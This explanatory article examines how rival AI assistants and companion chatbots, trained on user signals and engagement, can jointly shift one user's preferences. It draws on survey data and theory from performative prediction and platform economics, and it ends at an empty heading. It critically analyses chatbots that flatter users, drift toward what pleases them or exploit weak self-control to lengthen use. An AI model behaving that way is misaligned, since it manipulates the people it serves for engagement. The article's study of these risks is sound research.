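# Competing AI Assistants and Companions That Shape the Same Users

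## Assistants, companions and the people who use several of them

An AI chatbot is a program that holds conversations in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn from very large collections of text how to write text piece by piece. An assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a general-purpose chatbot that people use mainly for tasks, questions and advice. A companion, such as Replika or Character.AI, has a lasting persona and offers the user a relationship with it. Rival companies sell both kinds, usually with a free version, and many people use more than one chatbot. Each company tunes its product partly on whether people like it and come back.

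A bookkeeper at a small building firm might ask ChatGPT in the morning to draft a letter to a client who has not paid. Unsure whether the late-payment interest is right, she pastes the letter into Gemini and asks it to check. At night she tells a Replika companion that the client humiliated her on the phone, and it replies that she deserves better. OpenAI, Google and Luka, which makes Replika, each hold a record of one part of her day, and normally none of them can see the rest.

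Looking at each product alone could miss the three systems' joint effect on her. Suppose the evening conversation leaves her surer that the client is a cheat. The next morning she asks for a harsher letter, likes it, and clicks the thumbs up. OpenAI now has a data point in favour of harsh letters, and nobody there can tell where her wish came from. Or Gemini might point out that the client has a fair objection to the invoice, and she might go to bed less angry.

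### Recommenders and chatbots

Much of the older research on how software shapes tastes concerns recommenders, systems that select existing items, such as videos or posts, to show a user. Other people can see the same items, and a critic can look them up afterwards. A chatbot writes new text for one reader, and usually nobody else sees it. If the bookkeeper objects to a claim, the chatbot can also address her particular objection in its next message.

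The operator of a recommender has to guess what people want from their clicks and viewing time, whereas chatbot users write it out, sometimes in great detail. In a May 2026 survey of 1,000 Americans who use chatbots for social or personal purposes, 39% said they had told AI things they would not tell other people (*The Rise of AI Companions*, Imagining the Digital Future Center, Elon University, 2026).

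Recommenders and chatbots also adapt on different timescales. A recommender typically re-ranks its items for each user continually, while a chatbot company typically trains one model for everybody and replaces it every few weeks or months. Between replacements, the chatbot adapts to each user through the conversation, stored memories and instructions (28% of the people in the Elon survey had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them). So a result about recommenders that depends on a fixed catalogue, or on separate learning for each user, needs checking before anyone applies it to chatbots.

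### How preference training works

A language model fresh from its first round of training is good at continuing text and unreliable at answering questions. Companies turn it into a usable chatbot partly by training it on human preferences. In outline:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A person reads both and picks the better one.
3. From many such choices, the company trains a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
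4. The company adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started with.

The third step normally uses a formula. If the reward model gives answer A the score *r*(A) and answer B the score *r*(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for A gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

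The reward model therefore captures whatever influences people's choices, including things nobody meant to reward. For example, if people pick a warmer answer over an equally accurate plain one 55% of the time, the warmer answer scores only 0.2 points higher, but the fourth step pushes towards warmth in every conversation where it is an option.

It also matters who does the choosing. Companies often use paid raters who follow written guidelines. They can also use user signals, meaning data from users' own reactions, such as a thumbs up or a choice between two answers, as OpenAI has. A rater judges the letter to the client as a piece of work, while the bookkeeper is angry with the client and judges it from that position.

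### Engagement, and why companies count it

Engagement is measured use of a product, such as whether people return each day, how long a session lasts, and how many messages they send. Companies also track retention, the share of new users who are still active after a set period, such as a month. The four steps above don't require any of these numbers, since a rater who compares two answers doesn't know whether anyone will open the app tomorrow. Engagement optimization starts when a company trains or designs its product to raise these numbers, either directly or through signals that correlate with them. A company can do this without new training data by training two versions, giving each to a random group of users, and keeping the one that brought more people back.

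The reasons for caring are financial and differ by source of income. An Ipsos (2026) poll of 2,021 US adults, conducted in March 2026 for the research group Epoch AI, found that 31% had used ChatGPT in the past week and 4% paid for a subscription themselves, or roughly one payer for every eight weekly users. Fewer than 5% of companion app users subscribe, according to a figure from the ad-quality firm Deepsee.io cited in *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo concludes that companion apps are inherently under pressure to carry advertising. Advertisers pay for attention, so an app has more to sell when users spend more time in it.

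A flat monthly fee gives a company less reason to maximize the time users spend. The company pays for the computing power each message uses, so the most profitable subscribers are those who renew but write little. Companies also ration use, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted as many minutes as possible from everybody. In the Ipsos poll, 34% of weekly users said that at least once or twice a month they had to wait before they could send more messages. For assistants, then, whether users return probably matters more to the company than how long they stay. For companions, by contrast, Rijo describes the depth and duration of the relationship as the commercial metric.

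Investors add to the pressure, because they value a young company largely on how fast its user base grows and what those users might pay later. ChatGPT had 1.1 billion monthly users in mid-2026, but its share of assistant users worldwide had slipped to 46.4%, against 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude, according to Sensor Tower figures in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* (2026). SSRS's *Weekly AI usage up 36 million Americans in three months* (2026) reports that weekly use in the United States rose from 52% of adults in February to 65% in May. The level is less certain than the growth, because *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), put the share of adults who used chatbots at all in February at about half.

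Companion apps are a much smaller business. According to Appfigures data that Rijo reports, consumers had spent a total of $221 million on them by July 2025, across roughly 220 million downloads, and the top 10% of apps took 89% of the revenue. The business has grown since then, with romantic and adult apps alone taking in $162.8 million in the first half of 2026.

Daniel McCarthy, a marketing researcher at the University of Maryland's Smith School, and his colleagues (2026) found that every major model launch they tracked coincided with growth across the whole market. McCarthy had expected one company's gain to be another's loss, but that has not happened so far. New users presumably explain some of the growth, and existing users who add a second product would also contribute to it.

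### Informing, persuading and changing what someone wants

A chatbot can affect the bookkeeper in several ways that are easy to confuse. It can inform her of a fact she can look up, such as the legal interest rate on late payments. It can change a belief she can't easily check, for instance by convincing her that this client never meant to pay. It can change a preference, meaning what she wants or values. Perhaps she used to care most about keeping old clients and now cares more about not being pushed around. If the systems she talks to caused such a change and it lasts, it is a preference shift. A chatbot can also create a habit, so that she opens the app without really deciding to whenever a phone call upsets her, even if her beliefs and values haven't changed.

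Changes in a user's beliefs and preferences are hard to tell apart from outside because both show up as changed behaviour. One test is to correct the belief. Suppose a user who wanted to send a client a friendly letter about a missing payment now wants a harsh one. If she learns that the client's bank lost the payment and goes back to wanting the friendly letter, only her belief had changed. If she still wants the harsh one, her preference probably had. An experiment that asks people's opinion of a policy before and after a conversation can't separate the two without a follow-up like this.

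A preference shift isn't necessarily bad. People learn to like jazz from friends, or shorter emails from a manager, and few would object. The worrying shifts are those a person would reject if they knew what caused them, and those that happen because they are profitable.

The Elon survey gives some idea of where each kind of influence could occur, though its figures don't show that anyone changed. It found that 67% of respondents had asked a chatbot for advice on health, fitness or lifestyle and 41% had used one to think through major financial questions, where much of the content is information they could check elsewhere. Fewer had used one to explore their spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs (26%) or how to vote (11%), where values are more directly involved. The survey also found that 39% had used AI when bored or while doing something else, such as driving or cooking, which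 sounds more like habit.

### How common multi-homing is

Multi-homing is the regular use of two or more competing products by the same person. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed chatbot users in late 2025. Of 170 active users, 82.4% had used two or more assistants in the previous six months. The mean number used was 2.83, and just over half had used three or more. But the respondents came from Reddit forums on AI and from professional networks. Half were developers or students, and four in five used a chatbot daily. Among the ChatGPT users, 39% had an individual paid plan, about three times the rate the Ipsos figures imply for the general public.

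Better samples give lower figures, though how much lower depends on the question. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), which contains the tables from the Elon survey, reports that 53% of respondents regularly used one chatbot, 31% used two and 16% used three or more. Only 40% of daily users used just one. The survey used an online panel, matched and weighted to resemble the population. The question was about "AI chatbots or personalities", so someone with two personas on a single app may have counted as using two.

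The same respondents also ticked every chatbot they had used in the past six months, and the shares add up to about 2.8 chatbots per person, almost exactly the same as in the Reddit sample. The match is partly luck, because the lists of products differed (Elon's included Copilot, Meta AI and Alexa). Still, it suggests that technology enthusiasts may not be so unusual in trying several products. The larger difference seems to be between having tried a product recently and using it regularly.

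The Elon respondents all use AI for something personal or social. For adults in general, the best evidence comes from probability samples, which did not ask directly how many products each person uses but do allow a rough average. In the Ipsos poll, the shares of adults who used each service in the past week add up to 85%, and about 50% had used any service, so weekly users averaged about 1.7 services each. That average is possible if 70% of users have two services and the rest have one, or if 35% have three and the rest have one. The average is higher over a longer period, at about 2.4 per user based on the shares who ever use each of seven chatbots in Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026).

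Some of this multi-homing happens by default. Of the people in the Ipsos poll who had used Gemini, 47% had seen an AI answer at the top of Google's search results, and 61% of Copilot users had encountered it inside another Microsoft product such as Word or Teams. These people may have a second assistant without having chosen it, but it still counts when considering influence because its text reaches them.

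People also use rival products for the same kind of task. PYMNTS reports that 66% of its respondents used ChatGPT to manage their finances and 54% used Gemini. Those shares sum to 120%, so at least 20% used both. By the same arithmetic, at least 30% used both for learning and self-improvement. Two companies' models could be shaping these people's views on the same subject at once.

### Companionship without a companion app

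In *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, Elon University classed 27% of US adult internet users as AI companion users and described them as having "significant emotional or social interactions" with AI. Its definition is much looser than that description. One qualifying purpose was to amuse or entertain oneself, which 66% of the group had done. Only 20% had turned to a chatbot when lonely, and 9% had used one for romantic chat. Answers about friendship also depended on the wording of the question. When asked whether they consider AI a friend, 31% said yes, but only 17% chose "somewhat like a friend or confidante" when "just a tool" was among the other options.

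Narrower questions give much smaller numbers. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of US adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Ipsos found that 10% of weekly users, or about 5% of all adults, had ever used AI for friendship or companionship, which is close to Pew's 4%.

Most of this happens on assistants. Only 8% of the Elon respondents had used Character.AI in the past six months, and 1% used it more than any other chatbot, compared with 54% for ChatGPT. *AI Companions* (Linthicum et al., 2026), a report that grew out of a Stanford workshop co-organized with Anthropic, calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". The Elon figures support this. The product still matters, because a company that sells a relationship has different reasons to encourage confiding than one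 that sells help with spreadsheets.

Lawmakers have tried to distinguish companions from assistants by function. As Rijo summarizes the laws, California's definition of a companion chatbot covers a system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. New York's covers one that stores information across sessions, asks emotional questions unprompted and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. Both exempt systems that companies market for efficiency or technical help, so people could dispute whether the laws cover an assistant that somebody confides in every night.

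### How people divide the work

Surveys count the products people use but provide little information about what people do with the second one. In *One Is Not Enough*, Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten people aged 23 to 29 to log their chatbot use for four days, which produced 129 entries, and then interviewed the participants. They chose people who already combined at least two models, so the study can't be used to estimate how common such use is.

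All ten participants had a primary model for frequent tasks and turned to others when needed. Four had the same favourite for work and private life. Three kept their primary model for work and saw little use for it in personal matters, and three had one favourite for work and another for everything else. Some used different models for different stages of a single task. One brainstormed an application essay with ChatGPT and had Claude polish the style.

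Four of the ten users cross-checked facts, usually by pasting one model's answer into another. One gave ChatGPT's output to Gemini, asked for supporting evidence, then asked ChatGPT whether that evidence was correct. Another pasted Claude's opinion into ChatGPT to start a debate between them. In each case the user carries one company's text into another company's product, so the second model starts from the first one's framing.

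First impressions of AI models seem to last. Three participants still judged models by an early experience, and one had trusted Claude for writing ever since it first struck her as calm and ChatGPT as showy. Awan and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, while those who came to it from another product gave it 2.82. The first product may have shaped their tastes. The gap may also reflect selection, since people who have already tried another product could be harder to please.

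The checking that Pyo and colleagues describe was mostly about facts and work. Participants who used separate favourites tended to keep personal matters with one model, and one woman went to ChatGPT for emotional support as well as for workplace reports because "it already knows what I mean". Four sometimes stayed with a familiar model because explaining themselves again elsewhere felt like too much trouble. Ten young people, most of them graduate students, designers or developers, are weak evidence for a general pattern. Still, the pattern might hold because the client will tell the bookkeeper if the interest in her letter is wrong, but probably nobody will tell her if the companion has misread the phone call.

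## How several systems together change one user's preferences

The bookkeeper gave her thumbs up partly because of her evening with the companion. If OpenAI trains on many signals like hers, the next ChatGPT may write harsher letters, which could affect what its users later tell their companions. Machine learning theorists have studied such loops since 2020, first with one system and later with several.

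### A model that changes its own data

In performative prediction, deploying a model changes the data it later learns from. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that predicts the fastest way home from a concert. So many drivers take the recommended road that it jams. If the developers retrain the app on that evening's traffic, it will send people elsewhere next time, and the first road may be empty.

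Let θ stand for the model's internal settings and D(θ) for the data people produce once that model is in use. Risk(θ, D) is the model's average error on data D, by whatever measure of error the developer has chosen. Retraining means collecting data from D(θ) and switching to the model with the lowest risk on them. A model θ* is performatively stable if retraining gives back the same model:

θ* = the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ*))

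A stable model needn't be a good one. Another model might have made people easier to predict or please, and so had a lower risk on the data it produced. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, note that earlier work found cases in which the stable model has the highest such risk of any model. Risk also measures the developer's error, so a stable model can be bad for users without giving its developer a reason to change it.

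### Several companies with the same users

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to n competing companies. Company i deploys a model θᵢ, and its data come from a distribution Dᵢ(θ₁, …, θₙ) that depends on every company's model. In ride-hailing, one of the paper's examples, drivers and passengers compare several apps, so demand for each app depends on all the apps' prices. Applied to chatbots, the theory implies that the answers people prefer from ChatGPT depend partly on what Gemini and Replika have been writing to them.

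At a performatively stable equilibrium, every company's model is already the best one for the data that all the models together produce, so retraining changes nothing. Companies at this equilibrium don't take into account how changing their own model would alter people's behaviour, as they would in an ordinary (Nash) equilibrium. They may shift their users' preferences without trying to. The next section covers what they might gain by trying.

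Whether repeated retraining reaches such a point depends on three quantities:

- α measures how sharply a company's risk rises as its model moves away from the best one for the current data. It has to be above zero, so that there is a single best model.
- βᵢ measures how much company i's training signal changes when its data change.
- γᵢ measures how far company i's data move when the companies change their models.

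Narang and colleagues combine them into one number:

ρ = √( Σ (βᵢγᵢ/α)² )

If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one performatively stable equilibrium, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ. This condition means that people react weakly enough, and each company's best model is clear enough, that each adjustment leads to a smaller one. With ρ = 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its original size.

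More companies make the condition harder to meet. If βᵢγᵢ/α is 0.6 for every company, ρ is 0.85 with two companies, but with three it rises to 1.04 and the guarantee no longer holds.

Whether retraining converges also depends on which company affects which. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) replaces the single sum with a table of how strongly each company's model can shift each other company's best response. It uses the table to calculate the long-run factor by which the network amplifies a disturbance each round, and retraining converges if that factor is below 1. This condition can be looser than the 2022 one. For example, three companies in a ring, each affecting only the next with strength 0.6, fail the 2022 test at 1.04 but pass the newer one at 0.6.

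The same method shows how two products can be stable separately but unstable together. Suppose each company's model affects its own data with strength 0.5, so either would converge alone. If each also affects the other with strength 0.3, the factor is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and they still converge. If the cross-effect is 0.6, the factor is 1.1, and if the responses are linear, any deviation from the equilibrium eventually grows by 10% a round. In general, convergence is no longer guaranteed when the factor is above 1, but this doesn't prove that a particular market is unstable.

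### What the 2026 stability result adds

Before 2026, the main positive results assumed that people react weakly and smoothly. Farina and Perdomo drop that requirement by changing what has to be stable. To adapt their simplest example to chatbots, suppose a chatbot's warmth ranges from 0 to 1, and users want none when it is above 0.5 and as much as possible otherwise. No single model is stable in this case. A company that retrains only on the latest data will alternate between 0 and 1 forever, but one that retrains on all its data so far will settle close to 0.5.

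The second company has what theorists call no regret, which means that over time its average loss becomes no worse than that of the best single model it could have used throughout, judged on the same data. Farina and Perdomo prove that any no-regret method gives a stable mixture. If the company picked at random among the models it has deployed, no other model would do better, on average, on the data this mixture produces. The result also holds for any number of companies that each use a no-regret method on their own data, however strongly they influence people.

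A separate theorem covers one company whose data depend on the whole history of its models, as a listener's taste may depend on years of playlists. Modeling people who remember what they read and use several chatbots requires both extensions. The paper proves the two extensions separately, but the same argument would probably cover the combination.

Such a general result has a weaker conclusion. The companies' history of models is stable on average, even if each company keeps changing its model, but we can't infer from this where people's tastes end up.

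### A taste that two systems move

A small calculation can show what the joint effect on one person might look like. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Let p be the bookkeeper's taste in letters to clients, where 0 means always friendly and 1 means always harsh. Each week it changes by this rule:

p′ = p + 0.1 × Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − p)

Here wᵢ is system i's share of her use and xᵢ is how harsh its text is. If every system influences her, her preference moves a tenth of the way each week towards the average harshness of what she reads. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) assume a similar pull when they analyse a single recommender that wrongly treats tastes as fixed. They find that a recommender can polarize its users when it sticks more closely to what has worked so far.

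The user starts at 0.2 and divides her time equally between two systems. Where the table lists only one system as acting, she still spends half her time on the other, but its text doesn't change her preferences.

| What acts on her | p after ten weeks | Where p settles |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems, each offering 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.8 |
| Only one system, offering 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.8 |
| One system offering 0 and one offering 1 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
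| Only the system offering 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Only the system offering 1 | 0.52 | 1 |

When both systems offer 0.8, her taste moves by 0.39 in ten weeks. A laboratory study of one product, on people with no other influences, would measure a shift of 0.24. An experiment inside one company, comparing its product with a neutral version while the rival's product stays the same, would measure 0.15, the difference between 0.59 with the product and 0.44 with the neutral version. Both results would be correct, but neither is the joint effect. Adding the laboratory results for the two products gives 0.48, which is too high because both systems move her taste toward the same value, so each leaves the other less distance to move it.

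When two systems push a user in opposite directions, studies of a single product mislead in another way. One study would show that its product makes people friendlier, and the other that its product makes them harsher, but someone who uses both ends up in the middle. That could count as protection if she would want to be there.

So far the systems have offered the same thing every week. Now suppose both start at 0.8 and each company also moves its offer a tenth of the way towards her current taste every week. She and the two systems meet at 0.5. If the companies adapt three times as fast, all three meet at 0.35. In both cases the systems end up fitting her perfectly, so her ratings would not show that she once wanted something else. The meeting point is stable in the sense of the theory above, and its position depends on how fast the companies adapt compared with how fast she changes.

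### Two recommenders with opposite aims

*Influencing Bandits* (Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir, 2024) studies systems that shift tastes on purpose. In its model, each listener prefers one of two options, say jazz or rock. When a listener likes what the system plays, the share of the population that prefers that option grows a little. When the listener dislikes it, the other option's share grows.

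A system can sometimes promote jazz more effectively by playing rock. If jazz fans like 70% of the jazz they hear and 10% of the rock, playing them jazz strengthens their preference for jazz 70% of the time, while playing them rock strengthens it 90% of the time, because rejecting rock also reinforces that preference. But people may come to dislike a system that keeps playing music they dislike.

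The paper's last extension adds a second recommender with the opposite goal. Listeners choose between the systems based on how popular each is with people who share their taste. A system gains popularity when a listener likes its recommendation, and its rival gains popularity when the listener doesn't. Each system therefore has to weigh shaping preferences against losing listeners. The simulations don't include that decision, however, because both systems only try to shape preferences, and popularity only determines which listeners each one gets.

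Two patterns appeared after 1,000 visits. In some settings, one system best promoted its favoured genre by playing all listeners what they already liked, while its rival had to play them the genre they liked less. The first system attracted most jazz fans and most rock fans, and a majority of listeners came to prefer its favoured genre, though a smaller majority than if it had no rival. In other settings, each system played a single genre to everybody, and the population split, with most jazz fans using one system and most rock fans the other.

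Nadkarni and colleagues call these results preliminary and leave open what companies would do if they weighed both goals. Still, the first pattern suggests that competition penalizes a system for shaping people's tastes only when the shaping annoys them. If people enjoy the text that shifts their tastes, the system's popularity and influence grow together.

### Learners that end up with different groups

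Competing systems can also come to specialise in different groups of users without being designed to influence anyone. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) analyses groups of users who move towards whichever service makes fewer errors for them, while each service retrains on the users it has. A service that is slightly better for a group attracts more of its members, and retraining on them improves the service further for that group. In every stable outcome, apart from fragile ties between services, each group uses a single service.

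Specialization often helps users here. The total error over all groups never rises during the process. In a simulation with 50 groups, adding services lowered total error further, but some groups ended up worse off.

A "group" in this model can also be a type of task, which brings the model closer to multi-homing. Dean and colleagues mention one language model that attracts creative work and another that attracts homework questions. The bookkeeper and the participants in Pyo and colleagues' study who had separate favourites for work and private life are also examples.

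Services can also specialize too much. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) models people who sometimes choose a service out of habit and otherwise choose the most accurate one. When people choose out of habit at least half the time, in some markets a service fits its own users perfectly but becomes arbitrarily bad for everyone else, because it gets no data from them. This happens even though a model that serves everybody well exists.

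The paper's remedy is to let a service query its rivals' models and train on their answers, which works if those models are good enough for the population as a whole. Language-model developers already train on other models' output. This could make rival chatbots more alike, and similar chatbots would shift a user's preferences in the same direction, as in the first row of the table.

Both papers on specialization hold people's tastes fixed, and so does *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026), which models software agents that compare several platforms' recommendations for a user. It seems plausible that groups using different services would drift further apart if their tastes could change, but these models can't show that.

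### Which results carry over to chatbots

One number can rarely describe a user's tastes. The companion may change how the bookkeeper sees herself while ChatGPT changes how she likes her letters phrased. The rule for p still works with one number for each taste, but then the two products may never change the same number. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) gives some reason to treat tastes separately. In that study, short conversations made people's moral judgements more lenient or stricter in specific domains. The changes lasted at least two weeks and grew over that time, whereas the rule leaves p unchanged in a week without use.

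The assumption of fixed content doesn't hold for chatbots, because a chatbot writes its answer after reading the user's message. A chatbot that exactly matches the bookkeeper's taste doesn't change it. Two chatbots that are always 0.1 harsher than she is would move her from 0.2 to 0.3 in ten weeks, and they would keep moving her until she reached the end of the scale. One of them alone would move her to 0.25 in the same ten weeks, so here the separate effects add up exactly. Whether the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects therefore depends on how the systems respond to her.

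No company can observe how a user divides her time among rivals, but each can keep retraining on data whose causes it can't see. The 2022 model assumes that companies know each other's models, but they can retrain without this knowledge when each company's loss depends only on its own model. Farina and Perdomo's theorem requires only each company's own losses.

Companies release models at uneven intervals and train them on much besides user signals, so regular retraining describes the industry poorly. Even with ρ = 0.8 and a new model every two months, about 11% of the original distance would remain after ten rounds, or 20 months. The 2022 theorem also requires a single best model for any given data, which large neural networks generally don't have. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theory to several agents that learn by trial and reward,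 which is closer to how companies train chatbots, but its agents choose from small fixed sets of actions.

A company's aggregate data also may not show how any one person's preferences change. OpenAI's data could look the same month after month while the bookkeeper's taste for harsh letters rises and another user's falls.

The numerical thresholds and simulated market shares therefore don't carry over, but two more basic results do, because they depend on few assumptions. First, when people use several products that influence them, each company's data depend on its rivals' models. Second, a set of models can be stable even though its users' preferences have moved far from where they began. Specialization by task probably carries over in part, since people take different tasks to different chatbots, but free trials and preinstalled assistants make a complete split less likely.

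### Attributing a shift to one company

Courts already deal with harm that involves more than one product. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child in a social media addiction case, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026) reports that both companies asked for a new trial or a judgment overriding the verdict. Meta appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026).

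Each product's contribution is hard to measure. In the illustration with two systems offering 0.8, one system accounts for 0.24 of the shift if it comes first and 0.15 if it comes second. Averaging over the two orders gives each system half of the total, which is a reasonable convention, but an experiment could not discover that split. If researchers removed one system and the bookkeeper spent all her time on the other, her taste would still reach 0.59. The experiment would find that the removed system had no effect, and it would find the same if researchers removed the other system instead.

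Influence between systems is even harder to identify in real data. Mahrous and Di Pietro point out that each entry in their table is counterfactual, because it describes how one company's training would have responded if another had deployed a different model. Shared shocks can also look like influence. For example, many clients pay late in a recession, so harsh letters may become popular on every chatbot at once. Asking users won't settle the cause either, since the study of moral values suggests that people may not notice the influence.

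The longer studies published so far don't separate the effects of rival AI products. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants felt closer to a chatbot and found it more useful over successive sessions, whether or not the researchers had personalized it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human afterwards. Its researchers then worked with OpenAI on a month-long experiment that randomly assigned people to daily conversations about personal topics, other topics or whatever they liked.

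No published field study appears to have measured the joint effect of several companies' chatbots on the same people. One obstacle is access to data. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that the companies own much of the field data on their chatbots. The same review describes tools that let users donate anonymized chats, so researchers could in principle assemble one person's conversations with several companies' chatbots without asking the companies for them. A suitable experiment on two chatbots would need at least four groups of people, who would use both, only the first, only the second, or neither. It would also need a record of what people did with the time they saved.

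## When competition for attention helps users and when it harms them

Retraining can shift people's preferences without any company intending it. Companies may also shift them on purpose when doing so is profitable, and competition affects whether it is. The usual argument for competition is that users can leave. If ChatGPT starts flattering the bookkeeper into sending letters she later regrets, she can write the next one with Gemini, and OpenAI loses some of her usage. Multi-homing makes the threat of leaving more credible because she already has a Gemini account and knows roughly what it can do.

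A user's alternative to a chatbot can be a different kind of product. *Attention Rivalry Among Online Platforms* argues that antitrust analysis should focus on competition for attention, whatever products companies use to get it. On that view, a companion also competes with television. Chatbots may also be easier to leave than social networks, since the bookkeeper's letter is no better if her friends use the same chatbot. In *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content* (Zhang, 2025), by contrast, users care how many other people are on a platform, and one of two platforms ends up with the whole market.

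But people sometimes keep using a product they would rather use less. A company can also gain attention overall from a feature that makes its product slightly worse. Several models show what happens to competition in such cases.

### Longer sessions from value or from weak self-control

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare online platforms to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. Refilling the bowl may please the guest or make it harder for them to stop eating.

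Their user has two parts. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to whatever is in front of it. System 2 looks ahead, and its preferences count as what the user really wants. The user goes through a series of items, such as videos (or, in a chatbot, replies), and four numbers describe the experience:

- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- *W* is what the same time would be worth elsewhere.
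- *q*, the span, is the probability after each item that system 2 is still interested.
- *p*, the moreishness, is the probability that system 1 goes straight on to the next item, whatever system 2 wants.

The average session then has this many items:

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term counts the items the user wanted and the second those she consumed after she'd had enough. Her average net benefit is:

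(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If this is negative, system 2 doesn't open the app at all. With v = 3 and W = 1, the formulas give:

| Product | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.67 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Harder to stop | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| As hard to stop as she will accept | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

The second and third products both lengthen sessions from two items to three, but one raises the user's benefit and the other lowers it. A company that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the product more moreish and changes nothing else, sessions get longer until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in this case the version with the most engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. The company in their model means well, and its only mistake is to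 treat long sessions as evidence of satisfaction.

Moreishness, the quality that makes content hard to put down, isn't always bad, since moreish content may also be more valuable. Even without moreishness, engagement can be a poor measure of value when a product takes longer to deliver less. The paper's example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. A chatbot could similarly spread an answer over six messages.

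The model has only one platform, but a rival can be represented through W, the value of the user's time elsewhere. Suppose a better rival raises W from 1 to 2. The user will then open the first product only if p is at most 0.5, which means she accepts an average of at most one unwanted item per session, down from four. A good rival therefore limits how far a company can exploit weak self-control, provided that system 2 correctly predicts how long she will stay. A rival that is just as hard to stop using and leaves her no better off doesn't raise W, so it doesn't limit the company.

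Unlike video feeds, chatbots usually wait for the user to write something. In an extension of the model, having to choose the next item interrupts system 1, although previews of the options can tempt it again. In a chatbot, suggested replies or an offer of further help at the end of each answer might have the same effect as these previews.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways for a company to find out which kind of engagement it has. It can ask people how satisfied they were and compare the answers with session length. It can also add breaks and see how many people leave at them, since many departures are a sign of moreishness. Longer sessions combined with fewer users are another warning sign, but this one is harder to interpret when people use several competing products, since some may have left because a rival improved.

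### Why two companies can be worse than one

Competition can harm even a user who predicts her own behaviour perfectly. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models companies that each choose how addictive to make a free product and earn money from the time people spend on it. In this model, a more addictive product is less worth joining, but once the user has joined, each extra minute is worth more to her. She sees how addictive each product is, decides which ones to join, and then divides her time among them.

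If all the products were harmless, a user would strictly prefer to use them all. One company could then make its product slightly more addictive without losing her, and it would take some of her time from the others. The other companies have the same incentive, so addictiveness rises until she is indifferent between keeping each product and dropping it.

In one of the paper's examples, time *a* on a product with addictiveness *d* gives her 1 − e^(d − a), and each unit of time costs her 0.5. Solving it for three amounts of available time gives:

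| Time available | Addictiveness, one company | Her net benefit | Addictiveness, two companies | Her net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |

When a user has only 0.5 units of time, a single company gets all of it with a harmless product, so it gains nothing by making the product addictive. Two companies have to share her time, so each makes its product addictive to take some from the other. She would get a benefit of 0.19 from two harmless products, but with the addictive ones she ends up with less than she would get from a single company.

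If a user has one unit of time, a single company can lengthen her use until the product is barely worth having. A second company limits this, because she could drop one product and spend more time on the other. If she has two units of time, the products no longer compete for it, and each company behaves like a monopolist.

Multi-homing, or using several products at once, causes the harm in the first row. If the user could join only one product, competition would drive addictiveness to zero, because the more addictive product would lose her completely. A user of several products still gives each company some of her time, so a company risks less by making its product worse. Adding companies can have the same effect as reducing her time if the first moments on each product are valuable enough.

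The single company in the first row shows restraint because Ichihashi and Kim assume that it does what is best for the user when extra addictiveness wouldn't change its profit. They don't need this assumption if addictive features cost something to develop. If those features are expensive enough, competition makes products more addictive however much time is available, and the companies would earn more if they all accepted a limit on addictiveness.

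The result also requires a conflict between quality and attention. When a feature makes a product both better and more absorbing, competition gives users more of it, which benefits them. The paper is pure theory with one representative user, so it can't show which chatbot features involve this conflict.

### Usage limits and fees in the model

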